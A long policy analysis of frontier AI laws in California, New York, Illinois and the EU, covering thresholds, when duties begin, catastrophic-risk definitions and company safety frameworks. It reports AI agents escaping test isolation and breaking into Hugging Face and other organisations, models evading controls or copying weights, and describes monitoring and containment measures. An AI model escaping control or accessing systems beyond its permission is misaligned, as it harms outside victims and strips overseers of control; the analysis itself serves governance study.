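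Training thresholds may also come to cover too many models. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's account of the 2026 act, says only "a handful" of models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. It cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the count is uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. Most of those 200 would be well behind the frontier by then. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with little technical staff would spread their attention across all of them.

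### The case for keeping models

Any entity-based law would still need results from tests of particular models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge, since an evaluator can't give a biology test to a company. A model's release is also a clear point at which to require a report, and outsiders can check whether the report came out on time. If companies reported only at intervals, a dangerous model could reach the public between reports. The proposed duty to disclose big decisions is meant to prevent this, but someone would have to judge which decisions are big enough, which is about as hard as deciding what counts as a new model.

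Training compute also has practical advantages. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, and Timothy Fist summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023. They considered compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and noted that a high threshold automatically spares small developers. A company can also estimate its training compute in advance, so it knows early whether the law will apply. But Toner and Fist doubted that compute alone would work for long, partly because strict rules would encourage creative accounting. Some American bank customers similarly split large sums into smaller ones because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000.

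Spending is also open to creative accounting. If a company buys a $3 billion data centre and uses half of it to serve customers, it is unclear how much of the cost counts as research. This matters less for the largest developers, which would exceed a $1 billion threshold under almost any accounting method, than for a company near the threshold.

A company-wide law could also burden harmless work. If the company in the example used Small only to summarise emails, a badly drafted law might still require regular risk reports on it. The same law could miss a specialised laboratory with a dangerous biology model, because a test of company size takes no account of what a model is trained on. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. California's legislators recognised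 the general problem, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

Model-based laws can also be written to cover efficient models. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators changed it to cover only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. This excluded the cheaper models that the earlier version would have covered as training methods improved.

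Covering both the company and the model looks better than covering either alone. Security, staffing and the interaction of several models are properties of a company, so a law should address them at the company level. Tests and release decisions still have to focus on a particular model or system, and the law needs a separate trigger to cover small specialised developers.

### How hard would the change be?

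New York has already changed its company-level test once. A 2026 amendment, made before the act took effect, replaced the test of $100 million in computing costs with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster noted. The change affected little beyond the definition, since most of the relevant companies would meet either test.

A federal bill shows how a spending test might arrive. In July 2026, seven weeks after he and Trahan released their discussion draft, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 threshold and much of California's wording. Behind that threshold, it sorts companies by what they earned and spent over the previous 36 months:

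| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would need a framework and a yearly audit. Licensed outside organisations would also review very large developers, including their governance and how they monitor risk. The company in the three-model example would count as a large developer, assuming its revenue and spending had been similar in earlier years, but Small and Reasoner would still not count as frontier models. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to either model by changing them.

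The bill has not become law. As of late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Still, the text is evidence that the early frameworks have not made company-level rules unthinkable. Its drafters added a spending test to the model threshold without having to remove anything. If hundreds of models pass 10^26 by 2030, the threshold will exclude few serious developers, and the spending tiers will mostly determine which rules apply to a developer.

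Changing what companies must examine would take more work. SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents, and its requirements for what a framework must cover, all refer to a frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly defined catastrophic risk in the same way. To cover Small, Reasoner and their combinations, a legislature would have to amend each of these passages, and companies would have to assess systems that they can now leave out. The drafting would be manageable, and most of the companies' existing tests would remain useful. For now, the more likely obstacle is company lobbying against the extra duties. If that lobbying blocked the change, it would be a political defeat rather than lock-in.

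Switching from regulating models to regulating companies would be harder in the EU. The Commission can adjust the 10^25 training compute threshold by itself, but the AI Act places its duties on providers of particular models, and the code of practice follows the same structure. The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to make its duties apply to a company as a whole.

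## Do duties tied to a model's release come too late?

A legislature also has to decide when a developer's duties begin. The early frameworks tied most duties to release, when outsiders first get to use a model, and current laws have largely kept that timing. But in 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems.

### Why AI differs from cars and toys

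In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that AI needs different treatment from cars, toys and medical devices because a model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company has used it. Testing before sale works well for a product that mainly endangers the people who buy it. A car with weak brakes does little harm on the factory floor, so a crash test before the first sale comes early enough. The same is true of choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices.

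METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights and use them to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse the model. Or the model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights out of the company. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent anything employees or the model did in the months before.

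Theft is also the hardest of these dangers to remove. A developer can withdraw a public model that turns out to be dangerous, and it can cut off access for staff who misuse a model. But as long as the developer keeps the weights, somebody can steal them, even if nobody is using the model.

METR still thought that tests before release were probably necessary, since they can prevent a lot of misuse by outsiders. But it complained that companies and evaluators, including METR itself, had focused on them too much. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread use inside the company at the latest. It also wanted tighter security, monitoring of internal use, more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

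The least certain part of this argument concerned models acting on their own, because METR had no example of one doing harm outside its developer's systems. There were several such examples eighteen months later.

### From training to release

Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless that party mainly wants to develop or evaluate it. Selling access to a dozen selected companies therefore counts as deployment, but sending an unreleased model to METR for testing does not. A large developer must publish its risk summary by the time it deploys the model, so outsiders may have no chance to respond before deployment.

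SB 53 also imposes some duties before release. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. If the company is large enough to need a framework, the framework must explain how it secures unreleased weights, reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and handles models that might get around oversight. Such a company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law doesn't define "extensively" or give the Office power to stop internal use.

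New York and Illinois based their framework duties on California's, so the timing is broadly similar. The main exception is Illinois's audit, which is due every year regardless of when a model is released.

In the EU, most duties begin when a company places a model on the market, meaning it first makes the model available there. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. But a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which for a large model usually means before training has finished.

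Suppose a large developer that already has a framework begins a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 January. Training proceeds at a steady pace for 90 days. The company tests the model in April, lets all its staff use it from 1 May and releases it on 1 August.

| Date | Stage | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Training begins | The company's existing framework must already cover the security of unreleased weights | The company must notify the Commission within two weeks |
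| 30 January | Training passes 10^26 operations | The model becomes a frontier model, so the framework applies to it | No new duty |
| April | Testing | No new duty | No new duty |
| 1 May | Staff use begins | The company must follow its own procedure for extensive internal use, then send the state a summary of any assessment, normally within three months | Lawyers disagree about whether further duties begin here |
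| 1 August | Release | The public summary is due | The main duties on models clearly apply |

Californians would get the public summary seven months after training began and three months after the whole staff started using the model. State officials might learn about the internal use only a day or two before the release. Until then, the company's main legal obligation is to follow its own framework, so SB 53 adds little if the framework includes little about testing.

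OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU shows how one company interprets these duties. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They cover internal models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities internally and had reduced some safeguards to see everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

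California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that Bonta also accused the company of stonewalling his investigation.

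Anthropic similarly disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Meta has also disclosed an incident during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

These incidents confirm METR's main point. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental versions of its models, so even a good report at release would have come after the breach. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, drew the same conclusion in a post that Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

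However, the July breach also counts against the simplest remedy, which is to run the same tests earlier. It happened because OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities, as the 2023–2024 design tells developers to do. If OpenAI had run the same test in the same environment three months sooner, the breach might have happened sooner, although a less capable model might not have got out. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped more, but they also have limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

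The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. But OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at that level on 1 September 2026, more than a month after the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Developers discover an ability like this mostly by testing for it, so safeguards that are triggered by the test result cannot protect anyone during the test.

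SB 53 might not even have required OpenAI to report the breach. Under its definitions, a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts if it meets the law's high threshold for casualties or damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes evaluations designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI was testing for hacking, so that exclusion might not apply, but somebody would still have to show both the deception and the higher risk.

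Bonta could sue anyway. His complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53 and don't depend on whether a model has been released. An unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other statutes, so his may still rely partly on SB 53. Laws like these let the state respond to a breach, but they don't specify in advance how well a developer must isolate a model.

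### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escape?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's first round of requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

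The Commission has taken no further official action. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The obvious defence for the two companies is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the question as whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from the testing environment.

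One reply is that the exemption ends before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act also applies once a company puts an AI system "into service", and argues that this includes systems for the company's own use. Apollo Research likewise thinks there is a case that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally or uses its output in the EU. If a developer's engineers in Paris write code with an unreleased model, the exemption may no longer apply. The separate exemption for models that serve only scientific research is narrow.

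This argument is plausible for the May stage in the example above, but it is much weaker for April, when the company is only testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To treat them that way, the Commission would probably have to connect the failure to a duty that already applied, perhaps because the company had related models on the market.

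The Act also says that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so applying it to an agent that escapes and attacks another company would stretch its meaning, even though the attack happens in the real world. The companies seem to have the better reading of the text, at least for models that nobody was yet using. If a court agreed, the EU's main AI law would not apply when such a model attacked a European company during a test.

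### Moving in both directions

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence about a system's risks, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI described this as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to reason about.

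On 18 November it announced stricter rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and a model has to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) described what happens at each one:

- *Research.* Models train without live internet access. Monitors follow everything that frontier models do, and OpenAI has teams of models try to break out of the test environment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
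- *Use by employees.* OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors would notice if it didn't. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
- *Release.* The company runs more tests, goes through the alerts from internal use and has outside parties test its most capable models.

This is close to what METR asked for in 2025, and it shows that a large developer can work with earlier triggers. But eWeek put the extra computing cost during development at 20%, and OpenAI says its stricter evidence requirements delay releases. OpenAI also runs the reviews itself and can change the rules. SB 53 would make the rules binding if OpenAI wrote them into its framework, but only while they stayed there.

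American federal policy put more weight on the period just before release. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered making companies prove that such models were safe before releasing them. The June executive order instead created a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access to their models. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

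Early access lets officials examine a model before customers have it, which SB 53 does not. But these agreements are for testing before a *public release*, so they may do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research. They also depend on goodwill. Chan told Axios that outside testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access, and some testers said they now get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get.

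OpenAI supports both approaches. In the same document, it says it wants governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, and it calls for stronger security standards because of what happened during its own tests. The two measures are compatible because they address different dangers.

### The case for waiting until release

A regulator can see when a model is released. If a developer puts a model on sale on 1 August and publishes its risk summary on 10 August, anyone can tell that it broke the law. But nobody outside the company sees when a research team hands a model to the rest of the staff, so enforcing a law with an earlier trigger would depend on inspections, subpoenas or whistleblowers. Bonta's experience suggests that this can be slow. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few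 dozen redacted messages.

Release also increases the danger of misuse. A few thousand employees may use an internal model, while a public one can have hundreds of millions of users, including people who want to make weapons or commit fraud. Just before release is still a sensible time to check for those dangers.

Waiting until release also avoids burdening early research. Developers train many experimental models that they never release, and reporting on each would create a lot of paperwork about harmless failures. A badly written rule might also obstruct safety research, since researchers often need unreleased models with their safeguards removed to find out what those models can do.

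The first two points are good reasons to keep a duty at release, but not to make it the only one. The concern about research carries less weight because the laws don't cover small projects. The American laws start at 10^26 operations, so an earlier duty with the same threshold would not apply to university laboratories or most company experiments.

### What an earlier trigger would need

A duty that began at internal deployment would have missed the July breach, which happened during internal evaluations. Internal deployment is a natural trigger, because a company has to decide at some point to let its staff use a model. But to cover cases like the July breach, the law would have to apply from the start of training, or at least from the first test in which a model can run programs and might reach a network.

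At the start of training, though, there is nothing to test. Nuclear regulators can issue a construction permit before a reactor exists because engineers can calculate from the plans how it should behave. But AI developers can only roughly forecast a new model's abilities. The earliest duties would therefore have to cover the safeguards around the model: how well the company isolates it, who monitors it, how quickly someone can stop it and how secure the weights are. Tests of the model itself could follow as its abilities appeared.

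The law would also have to specify how strong these protections must be when no one yet knows how dangerous the model is. It could presume that a new frontier model is at least as capable as the developer's last one until tests show otherwise. If the last model was "critical" at hacking, the next would start its training under "critical" safeguards. This would be too strict for some models, such as small experimental ones, so the presumption should probably apply only to training runs above a compute threshold. The presumption would also fail the first time a model jumped a level, which is when a forecast would matter most.

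Training produces many intermediate copies of a model, and a separate report on each would be unmanageable. It would make more sense to write one safety document for the whole run and update it when something important changes, such as when the model first gets internet access. Most of the document could go to a regulator in confidence. METR accepted that openness sometimes conflicts with security, and a public description of a company's isolation measures could help an attacker or a model trying to escape.

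Finally, the definition of an incident would have to include escapes that cause no harm. A rule could require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage. This duty would be easier to enforce than most early duties, because the victim may notice the intrusion and report it too, as Hugging Face did.

California could add all this without removing anything or changing the report due at release. Legislators would have to widen the definition of an incident, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already mentions the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the Office of Emergency Services must already have a confidential channel for assessments of internal use. Companies might well oppose the change, but they could reuse much of what they have already built, so the release trigger in state law looks fairly easy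 to move.

The EU's version is harder to change. The exemption for testing is in Article 2, which sets the scope of the whole AI Act, so it limits every duty in the Act, including any that the Commission might add to the code of practice. The Commission can try to interpret the exemption narrowly, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases may show how narrow an interpretation the courts will accept. If that isn't narrow enough, the European Parliament and the member states would have to rewrite Article 2, which also protects universities and thousands of smaller companies that have nothing to do with frontier models.

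## Why do the laws centre on weapons and mass-casualty harm?

A developer testing a model has to decide which dangers to look for. In California, New York and Illinois, its legal duties concern "catastrophic risk", which covers only very large harms that a model causes in one of three ways. The EU's code of practice covers more kinds of harm, but weapons come first on its list too.

### The definitions side by side

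All three states set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but this is only part of their definition. Under the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm in one of three listed ways. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act list the same three.

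New York's earlier definition, in the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no single-incident test. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), has no casualty figure.

| | California, New York and Illinois now | New York's original text | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No number |
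| Single incident required | Yes | No | No |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help in making or releasing one | Making or using one | Making attacks or accidents easier or worse |
| Cyberattacks | If no human meaningfully oversees the model | If criminal and without meaningful human intervention | Also when people direct the attack |
| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, without human oversight | Most serious crimes, without human intervention | No separate category |
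| Loss of control | Yes | Only as something to test for | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Yes |
| Duty to look for other risks | No | No | Yes |

Expert-level help with a weapon might mean telling a student why an experiment keeps failing and how to fix it, as an experienced virologist could. Information doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. OpenAI's 2023 biology test used a similar baseline, a search engine alone.

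The second route in the state laws covers a model that carries out a cyberattack or commits one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. An AI agent that shut down a hospital network on its own would qualify if enough patients died. If a hacker supervised the same attack from start to finish, this route probably wouldn't apply, even if as many patients died. The EU code would cover both cases, because its test is whether a model makes large attacks easier.

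The remaining route is loss of control, where a model evades the control of its developer or user. For example, it might copy itself to an outside server or disable its shutdown mechanism. The model doesn't have to commit a crime, but the potential harm still has to exceed the threshold.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires companies to always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. The company then considers whether each risk is specific to the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread widely.

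Since the company does this sorting itself, it may keep only a few risks from a long list of candidates. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted some limit of this kind. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI.

The code's incident-reporting rules are much broader than the American ones. A company has ten days to report a single death if it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the death. It has 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health or property.

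### Where the list came from

The three American routes closely follow the early frameworks. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examined Anthropic's first policy, which divided catastrophic risk into misuse, mainly for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and autonomous action by models. The policy defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, "directly caused" by a model. State legislators set far lower thresholds and required only that a model contribute materially to the harm.

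The companies were one source of this focus, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was another. It singled out weapons, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control. OpenAI's four original categories, which included persuasion, match the EU's four almost one for one, but American legislators left out persuasion. Anthropic has since changed its risk categories, but the statutes still use the old ones.

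The laws centre on weapons partly because the causal story is easy to follow. A terrorist asks a model for help, builds a weapon and kills people with it. But if trust in elections falls over ten years, AI models will be just one possible cause, along with politicians, television and social media. Governments also had weapons inspectors and biosecurity specialists long before they had AI regulators, so developers and officials knew whom to ask.

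Developers can also test for weapons risks and act on the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But such tests are getting less reliable, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers can test for manipulation too, and in experiments AI-written content has influenced people as effectively as human-written content. So testability helps explain why companies started with weapons, but it is a weaker reason for leaving manipulation out of a law in 2026.

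Agreement between the parties probably mattered more. Republicans and Democrats both oppose biological terrorism, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on what counts as political manipulation. A California Assembly committee approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the Illinois bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that the bill passed the state senate by 52 to 5. These votes were on whole bills, so they don't show how much support the focus on weapons and mass-casualty harm had by itself. CNHI also reported that industry lobbyists wanted the states to create a "de facto" national standard, which would have been a reason to copy California's definition whatever it contained.

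### What the American definition leaves out

Suppose 400 unconnected criminal gangs each buy access to the same frontier model. Each gang lets the model run online scams without supervision and steals $5 million in a year. The victims lose $2 billion in total, twice the legal threshold, and the model's conduct is what the law describes, theft by false pretence without human oversight. But even if a court treated each gang's whole campaign as one incident, each would cause only 0.5% of the damage needed, so the developer's framework would not have to address the scams.

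New York's original text might have covered the scams, since it counted all damage that the release of a model caused or materially enabled. The developer could still have blamed the gangs, but that defence would have failed if the gangs' conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to consider the scams as a risk to economic security, or as harmful manipulation if they deceived enough people.

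Slow harm fails the single-incident test in the same way. If a model's bad medical advice contributed to 1,000 deaths a year, one patient at a time, no single incident would come close to 50 deaths. The harm would also fall outside all three routes, because bad advice is neither a weapon nor a listed crime, and a model that gives it hasn't escaped anyone's control.

Mass political manipulation and concentration of power may not injure anyone or damage any property, in which case there is no harm to count towards the threshold. If a developer's executives used its AI models to take control of a government without bloodshed, the models would be doing what the developer wanted. The state laws also exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so their definition wouldn't cover a president who used AI to gain power by legal means.

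The laws only partly cover harm from many interacting systems. SB 53 covers harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the model contributed materially, but it doesn't clearly cover a failure to which thousands of systems each contributed a little. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by almost $1 trillion within minutes, though most prices recovered the same day. A similar crash involving AI agents would not count even if the losses lasted, because all three states exclude falls in share value from property damage.

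Kasirzadeh made similar objections to Anthropic's policy in 2024, arguing that it paid too little attention to groups of models that are individually safe, to indirect causes such as an AI arms race, and to harm that builds up gradually. Legislators partly addressed indirect causes by replacing "directly caused" with "materially contribute". But the single-incident test makes gradual harm harder to include than it was in New York's first version.

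Automated AI research is also missing from the American list. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might help to produce a much more capable model before anyone knows how to control it, though the work itself hurts nobody. The state laws let developers decide whether to treat this ability as a route to loss of control and set a threshold for it. The EU code lists the automation of AI research as a possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control includes a mention of models that create or improve other models by themselves.

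Bengio and colleagues limited their report to risks arising at the frontier of AI abilities, and it has chapters on eight kinds. The state definitions clearly cover three of them: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They partly cover a fourth, criminal use. They don't cover manipulation, unreliable systems, effects on jobs or the loss of human autonomy. A developer can therefore comply fully with the state laws while assessing only some of what scientists consider frontier risks. This doesn't show that a safety framework should cover all eight. A company's biology tests don't help with unemployment, for example, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

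### How the list has changed

The definition has changed over time. CSIS found that California's vetoed SB 1047 had a broader definition that included $500 million in damage and other grave harm to public safety. According to a California Assembly analysis, an early version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. Legislators had cut the number to 50 by the time the bill passed. They had also narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk and adding exemptions.

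None of this shows why 50 is the right number. Kasirzadeh criticised Anthropic for the same lack of explanation and warned that developers might push for higher thresholds to avoid stricter oversight, though in this case the threshold fell.

Loss of control is the clearest example of a new category spreading from one bill to others. Among the American bills that CSIS compared, SB 53 was the first to list it as a separate route to catastrophic risk, in a clause of only nine words. Illinois, Massachusetts and New York then added it to their bills. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it reached New York when legislators replaced their own term, "critical harm", with California's "catastrophic risk".

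When New York adopted California's text, it dropped a requirement that dealt with a form of automated AI research. Its original act had required developers to describe how they tested whether somebody could use a model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A few months later, people in California began to debate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with little or no human input. New York's original requirement had partly addressed that danger.

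### The case for a short list

There is a good reason for the single-incident test, even though it looks arbitrary in the example of the 400 gangs. If legislators removed it, a model with 500 million users would exceed the casualty threshold once it had contributed to a serious injury for about one user in ten million. Almost any popular product contributes to injuries at that rate, including cars, ladders and search engines. Companies would have to treat ordinary accidents as catastrophic risks, and officials would have trouble finding the reports that mattered. Legislators could avoid this by setting a separate, much higher threshold for harm that builds up over a year.

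A short list of harms also limits officials' discretion in interpreting the law. An attorney general can show fairly objectively that a company failed to test whether its model could help someone make nerve agents. If the law covered threats to democracy, the attorney general, who is usually an elected politician, would have to decide which persuasive messages were dangerous.

American courts might not allow a manipulation category anyway. In 2024 a federal appeals court considered a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. It ruled that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. State AI laws also work mainly by making companies publish information, so adding manipulation to them would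 invite the same challenge. A company's report on nerve agents is much less likely to raise that problem.

Supporters of a short list can also point out that laws against fraud, discrimination and monopolies still apply to AI, since SB 53 and New York's act both state that their duties add to those in other laws. This partly answers the worry about scams, because fraud is already a crime. But fraud law mostly punishes the gangs after the theft. It doesn't require the developer to find out beforehand how good its model is at running scams.

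These arguments are fairly strong against including manipulation in an American disclosure law, but weak against including automated AI research. Testing whether a model can do a researcher's job raises no obvious free speech problem, and the first three companies to write frameworks were already looking at it by 2024. Older laws don't cover such a model, because nobody wrote them with one in mind.

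### Would a new category be cheap?

How hard it would be to widen SB 53 depends on whether legislators want to add another route to the same kind of harm or a different kind of harm. Adding a route is easier. Most duties in the law refer back to the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding nine words there would change what companies have to assess, manage and report. Legislators would also have to amend a second copy of the definition, in the law's whistleblower protections. A different kind of harm, such as damage to democracy, would also need a new threshold, because nobody can express it in deaths or dollars.

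Automated AI research doesn't fit well in the definition as a route to harm, because the harm might come years later and from a different model. It would be easier to keep the definition unchanged and add an eleventh topic to the ten that a framework must cover. The developer would then have to say how it tests for this ability and what it will do if a model has it.

Drafters have already tried to put quite different risks into the same structure. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* would have required a combined public safety and child protection plan, and it covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. The framework that SB 315 requires has no child protection part, but the attempt suggests that legislators think the framework design can suit risks other than weapons.

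Adding tests and staff for a new risk is harder than adding the risk to the text of a rule. Under the EU code, the people who evaluate a risk should have expertise in it, such as a doctorate or three years of relevant work, and the code treats 20 working days as an appropriate time for most evaluations. A virologist can't do the job of a specialist in persuasion, so each new category of risk requires new people and tests. But a company would also have needed those people if the law had included manipulation from the beginning, so the expense is a cost of covering more risks, not a switching cost created by the early focus on weapons. Google DeepMind, whose first framework did not cover manipulation, added a threshold for it in September 2025, about two months after the EU finished its code.

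The choice of regulator is more likely to be locked in. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois put its emergency management and homeland security agency in charge. Those are sensible places to report a chemical attack, but they have little experience of judging election manipulation or gradual harm. Adding such risks to the laws might mean moving the work to another agency or hiring staff with different expertise. That would be fairly easy now, since the agencies have barely started this work, but harder after ten years of hiring. New York has less of this problem because its new office is in the Department of Financial Services, which has no special focus on disasters.

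Evidence could also build up unevenly. Developers will test each new model for help with weapons, so within a few years they will have results for dozens of models and a good idea of which tests work. The state laws will produce nothing similar on manipulation or cumulative fraud. The 400 gangs would not generate an incident report. A legislator who proposed a new category would have trouble showing it was needed, partly because the law had never required anyone to collect the evidence. This would be a case of increasing returns, and it seems a more serious obstacle than the drafting or the staff. The laws are too new to show whether it will happen. Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

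California's yearly review will not correct this focus by itself. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their states' acts.

The EU code may supply some of the missing evidence, because companies that sign it must assess every new model for manipulation unless it is very similar to one already judged safe. They send their full reports to the Commission's AI Office but publish only summaries, and only when publication is needed to assess or reduce a risk. American legislators may therefore learn much less from these assessments than European officials do.

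## What happens when companies change the frameworks that the law relies on?

The American state laws hold each large developer to a safety framework that it writes and can change itself. California's SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, to publish the new version with a justification. The main attraction of this arrangement is that a company can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature, but it can also drop an expensive promise the same way.

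### What California can enforce

Suppose a company's framework sorts models into three tiers by hacking ability. In it, the company promises to pay an outside team to spend 20 days trying to get round the safeguards before any tier 3 model is released. In June the company finishes a model that might be tier 3. It wants to release the model on 10 July.

| What the company does | Can the attorney general act? |
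|---|---|
| Calls the model tier 3 and releases it without the test | Yes, because it broke its own framework |
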